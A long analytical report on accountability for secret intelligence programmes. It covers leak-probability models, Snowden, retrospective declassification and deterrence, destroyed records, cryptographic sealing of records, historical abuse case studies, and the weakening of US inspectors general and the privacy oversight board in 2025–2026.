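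### How long a secret lasts

Grimes, a physicist, built a simple model of how likely an unwanted disclosure is. He wanted to show that large scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon fall apart. The model assumes that a secret fails as soon as one person gives it away, by accident or on purpose. If *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a year, the chance *L* that it has come out after *t* years is:

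- φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N
- L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Here φ is the expected number of exposures per year. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that did come out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it happened:

| Secret | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
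| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Unsound tests at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He uses the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to give secret-keepers the benefit of the doubt. With 30,000 people, φ is 0.1155, and the chance of exposure within ten years is 1 − e^(−1.155), or about 68 percent. With ten people, φ is 0.0000409 and the chance is about 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,400. At the FBI laboratory's rate, the chance would be over 99.9 percent with 30,000 people and 2.4 percent with ten.

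The 68 percent figure largely follows from Grimes's assumptions. He used the NSA's total staff of 30,000 as the number of people who knew about PRISM and assumed an even chance of exposure after six years. He acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew. If only 1,000 did, the same method gives a leak rate per person thirty times higher, and the ten-person secret has a 1.2 percent chance of coming out within ten years.

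A more serious weakness is that all three secrets came out. Secrets that last never enter the sample, which pushes the estimated rate up. Grimes admits the possible bias but thinks his other cautious assumptions outweigh it. He also notes that even small conspiracies such as Watergate soon failed, but Watergate is another secret that came out.

In the model, each person's chance of leaking is also independent of everyone else's, and Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) repeats this assumption. Members of a secret unit, though, pass the same vetting, share loyalties and see what happens to colleagues who talk. Suppose there is an even chance that a unit's culture is strong enough to stop anyone in it from ever leaking. The chance of a leak within ten years among 30,000 people then falls from 68 to 34 percent, and adding more people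 can never raise it above 50 percent. But one person's disclosure can also encourage others to leak.

The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but a secret is plausibly less likely to leak when fewer people know it, which protects the deepest secrets most. Leaks are a reasonable check on a programme that needs thousands of staff, but a weak one on a compartment of ten people or on a guardian AI that does the work human insiders would otherwise do.

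### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked at the NSA for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. He said the official channels did not protect someone in his position, and he had a good case when it came to reprisals. The 1998 law let contractors complain, but Obama's directive did not mention them, and they did not get specific protections until 2018, five years after his disclosures.

Better protection for whistleblowers might not have made official channels work. The surveillance court had approved the telephone records programme since 2006, so an inspector general could have treated Snowden's objection as a policy dispute. Even a successful complaint would have gone only to people with clearances, so the public would not have learned that the government was collecting their telephone records.

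Snowden gave his documents to three journalists, Barton Gellman, Laura Poitras and Glenn Greenwald, whose first stories about them appeared in *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* in June 2013. Besides the NSA's collection of telephone records, they revealed PRISM, through which the agency obtained internet communications from American companies. They also reported that the NSA and its allies tapped fibre-optic cables and listened to the calls of leaders of friendly countries.

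Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks led to what Benkler (2014), in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*, calls the most extensive public reassessment of American surveillance since the mid-1970s. He counts nineteen reform bills in Congress within six months. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then issued a critical report, and a narrower telephone programme replaced the old one in 2015. Judges had been renewing the old programme for seven years before the leaks, so this is strong evidence that a leak can succeed where formal oversight has not, although only Congress could change the law.

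The Claremont Review of Books reports officials' warnings that disclosures by Snowden and others were damaging the country's ability to fight terrorism, stop the spread of nuclear weapons and compete with powers such as Russia. Outsiders cannot test much of this. A foreign target who stops using a telephone may have read about the NSA or may have had another reason, and the agency cannot publish its evidence without revealing more secrets. Sagar concludes that it is often impossible to measure the full harm from leaks. Revealing the telephone programme probably did little harm, since the board found little value in it. That reasoning does not extend to documents about spying on foreigners, some of which were only loosely connected to Americans' rights.

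The Justice Department charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he took refuge in Russia.

### Who chooses what the public sees

Snowden chose which documents to take, and a few journalists and editors chose which to print, though voters had not given any of them that authority. In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar accepts that a democracy cannot do without such people, because its official overseers depend on the executive for information. But leakers are hard to hold to account. They may have a grudge or a political aim, misread one fragment of a compartmented programme, or release only the papers that support one side, and nobody can question them about any of this if they are anonymous.

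Noden (2016), in *Politics*, reports that Sagar would justify a leak only if it reveals an abuse of authority, rests on clear evidence and avoids disproportionate harm to security. These tests are sensible, but the leaker applies them alone and may see too little of a programme to judge the harm. The legal scholar Gabrielle Appleby (2014), in *Grey zone*, asks how the law can protect leakers without creating an "accountability vacuum".

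Benkler proposes a new legal defence for people who leak information to expose serious government wrongdoing. Leakers would have to justify themselves to a court, as accountability requires, and could go free if they succeeded. They would still decide to publish before any judge had considered the decision, and a mistaken leaker could not make the information secret again.

Another reply is that officials also select what the public sees. A leaker's selection may be biased, but without leaks the public sees only what the agency chooses to release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* points out that the classification rules give no weight to the value of public debate. Officials often classify documents that describe unlawful conduct.

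Pozen wants to judge leaking as a whole, because a few reckless disclosures do not prove that tolerating leaks is a mistake. Sagar objects that nobody can add up the benefits and harms. Both are right, but it is more practical to ask whether anyone can check a leaker's story afterwards. The Church Committee and the oversight board could do this because they had access to the files and could look for what the newspapers had left out. Without such an inquiry, the public has only what the leaker chose to release and the agency's denial.

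### Whistleblowers in 2025 and 2026

The official route for whistleblowers depends on independent inspectors general, and Trump has fired nearly 20 of them across the government, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that legislators from both parties had already warned that the administration's actions would discourage whistleblowers.

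In February 2026 Democrats demanded to know why the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had taken months to send a whistleblower's complaint to Congress. Senator Mark Warner said the law allowed 21 days and called the delay "an effort to try to bury" the complaint, according to Newsday (2026). The law gives the inspector general 14 days and the agency head another seven, and the requirement to forward a complaint applies to those the inspector general finds credible. Whether officials broke the law therefore depends partly on the inspector general's own judgement, which is made inside the system.

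Officials can also delay whistleblowers by withholding the security instructions they need before going to Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require inspectors general to provide these instructions within seven days. Senator Ron Wyden welcomed this but wanted more, including protections that the committee had approved in earlier years. His amendment failed 8 to 9, with every Republican voting against it. He also objected that whistleblowers who fear retaliation would still have to let the agencies' directors see their complaints. The House committee's version would give the intelligence community's inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

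One recent disclosure recalls the domestic spying of the 1960s. In October 2026 Jill Fields, a former supervisory intelligence analyst at the FBI's Los Angeles office, told two senators that the Justice Department and the White House had directed the FBI in 2025 to investigate people protesting against immigration raids. The Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), written by her lawyers, alleges that the FBI investigated the protesters solely for their speech. It says she objected internally and suffered reprisals that forced her out. These are one side's claims, but the senators can use them to identify which orders and case files to request. Fields filed under a separate statute for FBI staff because the main law against reprisals in the intelligence agencies does not cover them.

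## Opening the records later

Under retrospective oversight, rules made in advance largely determine what the public sees and when, whereas a leaker decides this alone. An agency may keep its secrets now, but there is a credible prospect that outsiders will later investigate what it did and publish what they find. Officials who expect this have a reason to behave well while the files are still closed.

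Waiting makes sense because many secrets lose their value with time. *Not So Exceptional*, a chapter of Michael Colaresi's book *Democracy Declassified* (2014), describes how secrecy has helped democracies anticipate their rivals, deceive them and hold back their own capabilities. One of his examples is Operation Overlord, the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944. The deception that protected the landing had to stay secret until the German army had reacted, but the files would have helped few enemies thirty years later. The design of an atomic bomb, another wartime secret, can stay dangerous for much longer, so no single delay suits every record.

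### What delay does to the threat

Suppose an official could gain *B* by abusing a secret power, for example by tapping a political rival's telephone. With probability *q*, the records will expose him when they open in *T* years, and he will then suffer a penalty *F*. He cares less about distant harm than about harm now, so each year of delay multiplies the weight he gives the penalty by *d*, a number slightly below 1. He behaves if:

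B < q × F × d^T

In an invented example, he gains 10 from the abuse and would lose 100 if it were exposed, the chance of exposure is 50 percent, and *d* is 0.95.

| Delay | Weight of the penalty | Expected penalty, seen from today | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.774 | 38.7 | Behaves |
| 25 years | 0.277 | 13.9 | Behaves |
| 50 years | 0.077 | 3.8 | Abuses the power |

The threat of exposure stops restraining him once the delay reaches about 31 years. If the files open after five years, any chance of exposure above 13 percent is enough to restrain him. If they open after fifty years, even certain exposure does not restrain him, because the expected penalty is only 7.7.

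He may also die or otherwise escape punishment before the files open. If there is a 3 percent chance of this each year, the expected penalty at 25 years falls to 6.5, and the longest delay that still restrains him falls to just under 20 years. The normal American limit of 25 years for classified records would then be too long to restrain him.

Some people care what historians will write about them after they die, so the threat of opening the records may deter them for longer. It does little to deter an official who sincerely believes the abuse is right and expects later readers to agree.

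### Colaresi's evidence

Colaresi expects later disclosure to both restrain officials and reassure the public. Voters who know that someone will eventually check the files have less reason to suspect officials of using secrecy to hide incompetence, so they should be more willing to support secret work. If so, democracies with strong oversight should do better against foreign rivals.

Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, tested this with a new dataset on democracies' press freedom, legislative oversight powers, and freedom of information laws that cover national security. He used a Bradley–Terry model, in which a side of strength *a* has an a/(a + b) chance of winning a dispute against a side of strength *b*. For example, a hypothetical country of strength 3 would win 60 percent of its disputes with a country of strength 2, or 67 percent if better oversight raised its strength to 4. Colaresi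 found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win international disputes than those without it, and could expect to inflict more casualties on their enemies.

Disputes won and enemies killed measure military success, and an unlawful operation could add to both. The result is therefore evidence against the fear that later disclosure weakens a country, but it does not measure whether officials abuse their powers less.

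Bell and Martinez Machain (2018), in *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis*, examined whether democracies with more retrospective oversight keep more secret in the present, a step in the argument that they believed nobody had tested. They used data on private mobilisations, in which a government readies its forces without announcing it, and compared democracies with different levels of oversight. They concluded that political institutions can affect military effectiveness. But a link between oversight and private mobilisation could mean either that the public trusts the overseers and so allows more secrecy, or that the overseers are easy to get around.

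Closely watched democracies win disputes more often, which makes it harder to believe that strong oversight cripples foreign policy. It is much harder to show that oversight causes the wins. Rich and stable countries may have both good parliaments and good armies. A government that expects its files to open may also pick only the fights it is sure to win, which would improve its record without making it any stronger, though voters might welcome that. Institutions also change slowly, so the same few countries, with much the same laws, appear in dispute after dispute. Colaresi has put his data online, so other researchers can check the work.

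Helga Hernes, a former head of the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, points out that expert bodies like hers mostly monitor how the state spies on its own citizens and rarely deal with foreign policy. It is not obvious how overseeing domestic surveillance would help Norway win a dispute abroad.

Following one country over time avoids some of these difficulties. In *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, Nedal and Schramm (2025) studied secret American attempts to change foreign governments. These were most common in the 1950s and 1960s, fell sharply before Congress reformed oversight in the mid-1970s, and surged again under Reagan, when many of the new rules were still in place. Laws and committees alone therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. Nedal and Schramm give more weight to congressional attention, which they measure by how often members discussed the subject on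 the floor. A speech can endanger a covert operation even when the speaker supports it, because it gives journalists and foreigners a reason to look. But weariness after Vietnam, or something else, may have both raised congressional attention and discouraged intervention.

In an article for the website Good Authority (2014), Colaresi writes that the United States led the democracies in 1975 in its tools for investigating past security policy, but had fallen toward the middle by 2005. He calls oversight a "Red Queen's race", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place, because agencies adapt and their overseers have to adapt too. He recommends bodies of experts with security clearances, like Norway's, that report to the legislature and can publish what they find.

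Gibson replied in Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) that Colaresi neglects inspectors general, who work inside the executive branch. Gibson thinks intelligence already has too many overseers. He accepts that exposure can hurt a president, since Watergate ended Nixon's presidency and Iran-Contra lowered Reagan's approval. But both scandals broke within about two years of the main events, so they are weak evidence about a threat that lies decades away. Gibson would rather have Congress examine policies as they happen. He quotes James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence when Snowden's documents came out, who thought the government would have avoided its trouble over the telephone records programme if it had explained it to the public from the start, which, if he was right, means the programme never needed to be secret.

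### Why files stay closed

The threat also depends on someone reviewing the files, and there are far too many to review. Hathaway (2021), in *Secrecy's End*, estimates that the United States produces close to 50 million classified documents a year. If each reviewer could judge 100 documents a day, 250 days a year, the government would need 2,000 reviewers to keep up with new documents, and more to reduce the backlog. Elizabeth Goitein (2023) said in Senate testimony that declassification has "no hope of keeping pace", so that even properly classified information stays secret long after it has stopped being sensitive.

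Much of this material should never have been secret. The chairman of the House oversight committee told a 2016 hearing that estimates of the share wrongly marked ranged from 50 to 90 percent. These estimates are insiders' impressions and should be treated with caution, but Hathaway gives a good reason to expect a high share. Officials' incentives almost always favour classifying a document, and at a higher level than it needs. Michael Hayden, who ran both the NSA and the CIA, once complained that an email wishing him a merry Christmas was marked Top Secret. Pfaff and Miller (2021) report in *From a Whisper to a Shout* that the cost of protecting secrets more than doubled between 2007 and 2017, from $8.65 billion to $18.39 billion.

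The volume of records lowers the chance that an official with something to hide will be exposed, because an incriminating memorandum is one document among millions. The executive order forbids classifying information to conceal a crime, but somebody has to find the document before anyone can invoke that rule. Condon (2014) argues in *Illegal Secrets* that the law on public access to information does not adequately settle when a government may keep its own illegal acts secret.

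Release dates also slip. The government missed its deadline for the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion by weeks, but historical records can run years behind. The law requires the State Department to publish each volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS), the country's official documentary history, within 30 years of the events it covers. In its *Report to Congress on FRUS for 2025*, the department admits that the process for acknowledging old covert actions in the series "effectively halted" in 2016, which held up volumes on several presidencies. The department reports some progress in 2025.

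The commission on the September 11 attacks wanted the public to see as much of its work as possible. Ten days before the attacks' 25th anniversary, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on declassification, was still pressing agencies to review two sets of the commission's records: a summary of the President's daily intelligence briefings, and memorandums on senior officials of the Clinton and Bush administrations (*Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records*, 2026). A researcher who wants a particular document can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) finds that most appeals take many years. It recommends penalizing agencies that are slow to hand over records and requiring agencies to follow the panel's earlier decisions.

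A release date still has some deterrent effect even if it might be postponed. Suppose the official in the example thinks the agency might get a five-year date postponed to fifty years. He goes ahead only if he thinks the chance of postponement is above about 82 percent. An official who has seen a few deadlines pass without a release may well think it is that high.

The penalty can also shrink. Colaresi complained that publishing a summary of the Senate's study of CIA interrogations had taken five years, that nobody had been punished, and that a future torturer could expect the censors to remove his name. If the penalty is 20 instead of 100, even the prospect of exposure after five years no longer restrains the official in the example.

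Hathaway would greatly expand automatic declassification, under which a document is released on a set date unless someone acts to stop it. This would ease the shortage of reviewers, at the risk of releasing something harmful that nobody had read. The Public Interest Declassification Board spent part of 2025 on the use of AI to speed up reviews. Software could get through the backlog much faster than people, but if trained on past decisions, it would also withhold too much. Meanwhile, CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a Defense Department proposal to let the Secretary of Defense withhold "controlled unclassified information", a category that could cover a wide range of defence records.

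### Files that no longer exist

An official who fears disclosure can destroy the evidence. In 1973, Helms and Gottlieb destroyed the main files on MKULTRA, the CIA's drug experiments. Some financial papers survived because budget staff had stored them elsewhere, and the CIA found them in 1977 while answering a freedom of information request.

In November 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes from 2002 that showed the interrogation and detention of two prisoners. Jose Rodriguez, the head of its clandestine service, gave the order. According to the Senate committee's 2014 study, a senator's proposal for an independent commission on the treatment of detainees had renewed interest at CIA headquarters in destroying the tapes. The agency authorised the destruction the day after the Senate rejected the proposal. The press reported the destruction in 2007, and a prosecutor investigated but decided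 against charges in 2010. The destruction backfired in one respect, because it led the Senate committee to read the written cables about the interrogations, and what the staff found there led to the full study.

A threat of investigation that ought to prevent abuse can also lead people to destroy records. Suppose that destroying the records would cut the official's chance of exposure from 50 to 10 percent. With a five-year delay, his expected penalty for the abuse falls from 38.7 to 7.7, which is less than the 10 he gains, so he goes ahead. An expected penalty of 2.3 for destroying the records would be enough to deter him. If he has already committed the abuse when he learns that an inquiry is coming, destroying the records saves him 31, so the expected penalty for destroying them must be that large to stop him.

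Copies held elsewhere help, as the MKULTRA budget papers show, but compartmentation limits how many exist. Some conduct also leaves no record. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports on new guidance about which AI-related materials agencies must keep. The guidance sets no single rule for all agencies, so much will depend on what each decides to preserve.

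### Sealing a record in advance

Cryptography can reveal that a file has been destroyed and prevent an agency from rewriting it unnoticed, though it cannot stop anyone from burning it. The basic tool, a commitment, works like a sealed envelope left in public view. Suppose the agency in the earlier example approves the sale of faulty missile parts, and the law requires it to seal the decision.

1. The agency writes the record, *m*, with the date, the names of those who approved the sale and their reasons.
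2. It picks a long random number, *r*, and stores it with the record.
3. It puts both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The result is c = H(m, r). With the common function SHA-256, *c* is 64 characters long.
4. It publishes *c* that day, somewhere it cannot later alter, such as a newspaper.
5. When the record is due to open, it releases *m* and *r*. Anyone can run the formula again and check that the result matches the string in the old newspaper.

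The published string reveals nothing useful about the record. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a few likely texts, such as "approved" and "refused", and test each one. To swap in a more flattering record later, the agency would need two different texts that produce the same string. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second.

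The hash function used to seal a record may not stay secure for fifty years, however. MD5, a hash function from 1992, was in wide use when researchers found different inputs that produced the same hash in 2004. An agency would have to seal its old records again under a newer function before the old one failed. It could also combine each day's records into one published string. This would hide the number of decisions it had made from outsiders, and the agency could still open a single record later without opening the rest.

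If the CIA had sealed its interrogation tapes in 2002, it would have had nothing to match the seals when the time came to open them, although the seals could not have restored the tapes it destroyed in 2005. A law could treat an agency's failure to open a seal as evidence against the agency, which would create the penalty for destruction that was missing in 2005.

### Checking a record that stays secret

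A commitment is of little use to the public until it opens, but a zero-knowledge proof lets people check something about a record while it is still sealed. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still does not know which ball is red.

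Mathematicians can build similar proofs about sealed documents. If the rules limit surveillance orders to 90 days, an agency can prove that the dates in a sealed order are at most 90 days apart without revealing the dates or the target.

Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, went further and let the rule stay secret too. In a simple version, a court seals its interpretation of the law, the agency seals its records, and the agency publishes a proof that the records obey the sealed rule. The public sees neither the rule nor the records, but it can check that the agency followed the rule the court had set at the time, and that nobody changed the rule afterwards to fit what the agency had done. The seals sit on a blockchain, a public ledger with so many copies that no one party can rewrite it. Goldwasser and Park chose seals that no future computer,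 however powerful, could break, but this means an agency with unlimited computing power could in theory cheat, because no seal can guarantee absolutely both that its contents stay secret and that they can't be changed.

Their scheme shows that an agency obeyed a rule, which is worth little if the rule allows everything, so someone independent still has to read the rule. The NSA, for example, could have proved that it obeyed the secret legal interpretation behind the telephone records programme without the public learning how much that interpretation allowed.

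Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system for ordinary federal courts, where judges issue sealed orders for people's electronic data in criminal cases and often forbid the company holding the data from telling its customer. The judge, the investigators and the company each publish commitments to what they did. They then prove that their actions were consistent, for instance that the investigators asked the company only for data the judge had allowed.

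The system can also produce public totals without revealing any one judge's figures. Suppose three judges have issued 4, 7 and 2 orders. Each splits the number into three random-looking parts and sends one part to each of three computers:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 | −9 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge B | −2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Judge C | 6 | 1 | −5 | 2 |
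| Sum | 14 | −3 | 2 | 13 |

Each computer publishes only its own sum, and the three sums add up to 13. No single computer can work out how many orders any judge issued. Frankle and colleagues built the main parts and found them fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

None of these methods can show whether a record is true. In a 1970 paper, the heads of the CIA and the FBI falsely told Nixon that mail opening had stopped. If they had sealed the paper, anyone could now confirm that its text was unchanged, but that check would not reveal the false claim.

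Proofs about sealed records cannot show that the set of records is complete. The system for the federal courts offers some protection, because a company that receives a demand seals its own record of it, and a demand with no matching order would stand out. This fails if the company colludes, as the telegraph companies did in SHAMROCK, or if no company is involved. There was no second party to the searches that FBI staff made through the uncounted filter. The agency would have had no record of those searches to seal, and every proof about its recorded searches would still have come out correct.

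## Whether accountability lasts over decades

Release dates and sealed records help the public only if somebody, decades later, still has the power and the will to open the files and act on them. Over that time, accountability could decay as agencies learn to get around their overseers, rise after scandals and fall with neglect, or slowly improve as laws and permanent oversight bodies accumulate. The American record since the 1970s looks like a mixture of the last two. Attention to the secret agencies has come and gone, but many of the laws passed after each scandal have remained. Since January 2025, however, President Trump has disabled some of the bodies those laws created, and did so within days.

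### How long abuses stay hidden

The table lists fourteen secret programmes that broke the law or that later inquiries condemned. The exposure year is the year a substantial account first reached the public.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to Iran (US) | 1985 | 1986 | 1 | A Lebanese magazine |
| CIA interrogations | 2002 | 2004 | 2 | The press |
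| Police break-ins in Quebec (Canada) | 1972 | 1976 | 4 | A former officer's testimony |
| CHAOS (US) | 1967 | 1974 | 7 | The press |
| NSA telephone records | 2001 | 2013 | 12 | Snowden's leak |
| NSA watch lists | Early 1960s | 1975 | About 13 | The Church Committee |
| COINTELPRO (US) | 1956 | 1971 | 15 | Burglars |
| Shin Bet perjury (Israel) | 1971 | 1987 | 16 | A prisoner's appeal |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | 1975 | 22 | The Rockefeller Commission |
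| MKULTRA (US) | 1953 | 1975 | 22 | The Rockefeller Commission |
| SHAMROCK (US) | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | The press and the Church Committee |
| FBI mail opening | 1940 | 1975 | 35 | Congressional inquiries |
| Undercover policing (Britain) | 1968 | 2010 | 42 | Activists and a former officer |
| Political surveillance (Norway) | Late 1940s | 1996 | Nearly 50 | A parliamentary commission |

The Canadian case began in 1976, when a former constable of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, on trial over a bomb, testified that he had helped break into a left-wing news agency in Montreal. The government appointed the McDonald Commission in 1977. Officers had also burned down a barn to prevent a meeting and secretly copied the membership list of a separatist party. The commission recommended taking security intelligence away from the police, and in 1984 Parliament created a civilian agency with its own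 review committee.

Israel's Supreme Court freed an army officer in 1987 after the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, admitted that its interrogators had lied in court about how they got his confession. The Landau Commission found that such perjury had been routine since 1971. It recommended against prosecuting anyone and approved "moderate" physical pressure in future interrogations. Exposure ended the perjury, but some of the methods it had concealed then had official approval until the Supreme Court prohibited them in 1999.

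Norway's Lund Commission reported in 1996 that the police security service had unlawfully tapped telephones and kept files on communists and others on the left for decades. During the inquiry, the service had asked Germany for East German secret police files on commission member Berge Furre. When this came out, the head of the service and a cabinet minister resigned.

From 1968, a London police squad sent undercover officers into political groups for years at a time. Some had sexual relationships with women who did not know they were police, and some used the identities of dead children. In 2010 activists unmasked an officer from a later national unit, and a former member of the London squad began talking to the press. A public inquiry opened in 2015. Its chairman concluded in 2023 that the squad's early work had not justified its methods, and that the squad would soon have been closed if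 the public had known about them.

The median delay in the table is 15.5 years, though some dates are debatable. For example, *USA Today* described the NSA's collection of telephone records in 2006, but officials did not confirm it until 2013. The Canadian police had also been opening mail illegally long before 1972.

A larger problem is that the table can include only abuses that came out, so the true median is almost certainly longer. If seven more such programmes are still secret and each stays hidden for at least 30 years, the median for all twenty-one is 30 years. If fourteen more are still secret, half of all such programmes have never come out.

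Recent abuses seem to emerge faster partly because the slow ones have not emerged yet. The three programmes in the table that began after 1976 took 1, 2 and 12 years to come out, against a median of 22 years for the earlier ones. A gap like this can appear even if delays have not changed. Suppose that delays of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 years have always been equally common. Every abuse that began in 1950 would have come out by now, with a median delay of 25 years. Of those that began in 2005, only the ones with delays of 5 and 15 years would have come out, with a median of 10 years.

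Six of the fourteen programmes became public in 1974 and 1975, during one burst of investigation. If those investigations had come ten years later and nothing else had changed, the median time a programme stayed hidden would be 20 years. How long an abuse stays hidden therefore depends partly on when someone investigates.

No permanent overseer exposed any of the fourteen programmes. That is a poor result, but most of the programmes began before such overseers existed, and this count would miss any abuse that an overseer stopped early and in private.

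### Scandal, attention and neglect

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, has built a theory around such bursts. In *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (2004), he argued that weak review by Congress during the Cold War had allowed a dangerous erosion of civil liberties. In 1975, Congress began what he calls an experiment in accountability, and in *Spy Watching* he examines whether it worked.

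His answer is a "shock theory", which Slick (2018), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, a review of the book, explains using the "police patrols" and "fire alarms" of earlier research. A scandal or failure attracts sustained press coverage, and Congress responds to this alarm with a short, well-publicised investigation and perhaps a new law. For a while the committees monitor intensively, as a police patrol would. Then members turn to other matters, the patrols lapse and the next scandal develops. Members have good reason to lose interest because they are under constant pressure to raise money for the next election (Johnson 2006, *Our elected guardians have been asleep*).

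The years after 1976 fit the theory only partly. Congress set up permanent committees and passed new laws, and the Iran-Contra scandal followed ten years after the Church Committee's report. Johnson classes Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate committee in the early 1980s, as an "ostrich" in his first years there. But Edward Boland, the first chairman of the House committee, started as a "cheerleader" who protected the agencies from intrusive questions and ended by sponsoring a ban on spending for covert programmes in Central America. Reagan's officials secretly got around the ban, so the scandal grew out of evasion of a strict rule as well as neglect. Boland's change of mind also supports another of Johnson's conclusions, that "personality matters".

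The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a different kind of shock because they exposed a failure to prevent an attack, which created pressure to give the agencies more power. Congress investigated the failure and reorganised the agencies in 2004. Meanwhile, few legislators were told about the CIA's interrogations or the NSA's new surveillance. When the Democrats won Congress in 2006, their Senate leader, Harry Reid, said that there had been "no oversight in recent years". A shock can therefore lead Congress to investigate one problem energetically while neglecting another, which a single cycle of attention does not describe.

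After Snowden's leaks in 2013, Johnson called Congress "a reactive institution", according to the University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight*. Yet he acknowledges that months of front-page coverage produced only a modest legislative response, which is a difficulty for the theory that coverage drives reform. The later neglect of oversight fits that theory better. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the telephone programme, fell to a single member less than four years after the leaks. Before losing its quorum, the board finished several classified reports, but not a planned public report on surveillance under a Reagan-era presidential order. It did not regain a quorum until October 2018.

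Johnson's theory describes the rise and fall of attention fairly well, but it is hard to test because it does not predict how long each stage lasts. The shocks of 1974, 1986, 2001 and 2013 came 12, 15 and 12 years apart, and in hindsight one could find a period of neglect before almost any scandal. There is also some evidence of routine patrols, as *Governing in the Absence of Angels* cites research from 1990 suggesting that Congress as a whole had begun to patrol more, though that research was not specifically about intelligence.

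### What has stayed

Comparing an NSA analyst in 1970 with an FBI analyst in 2025 suggests that accountability has slowly improved. The NSA analyst worked from watch lists that no statute, court or permanent congressional committee controlled. The FBI analyst had to follow written rules to search for an American's name, and Justice Department lawyers reported violations to a court. The published count of these searches has been incomplete, but there was no published count in 1970.

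Most of these changes have lasted longer than the scandals that produced them. The permanent committees are fifty years old, and the surveillance court is nearly as old. The reviewers who found the FBI's improper searches were doing routine work, which Johnson's theory predicts only for a while after a scandal.

Lawyers inside the agencies and the Justice Department may be the most durable check, because they work there whether or not Congress is interested. Lester (2012) distinguishes these internal controls from external ones such as committees and courts in *When Should Secrets Stay Secret?* She concludes that internal accountability has stayed "relatively strong and stable", while external accountability breaks down at certain turning points. The CIA's secret prisons, as she describes them, are a serious exception. The agency's director authorised the programme directly, very few people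 knew about it, and there was little independent internal oversight, although the inspector general had a legal right to see everything. Internal lawyers may stop an agency from breaking a rule, but they can also interpret the rule to allow what the agency is doing, as when Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding in 2002.

Slick, a former CIA officer, thinks American oversight is already more diverse and intrusive than any other country's. He therefore rejects Johnson's proposal to supplement the committees with a citizens' board whose members would be chosen by Congress, the Supreme Court and the President. He may be right about the number of overseers, but the number of institutions does not show how well they work or how easily a president can remove their members.

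### American watchdogs in 2025 and 2026

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. According to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*, an email dismissed them immediately, citing "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal. Eight of them sued, including the inspector general of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

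In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law when he dismissed the inspectors general of eight agencies. "That much is obvious," she wrote. She still refused to reinstate them, because he could dismiss them again after giving 30 days' notice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing, since she put off deciding on other remedies until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case. Even if the President obeys the law, an inspector general gets only a month's delay and an explanation. By the time of the ruling, Trump had nominated successors at five of the eight agencies.

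The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost most of its members in the same week. Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign, and Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, lost their posts and sued. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three of its five members for a quorum. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a judge reinstated both men in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order on 1 July. The appeals court thought the government would probably win because the board's statute does not clearly limit the President's power to dismiss members.

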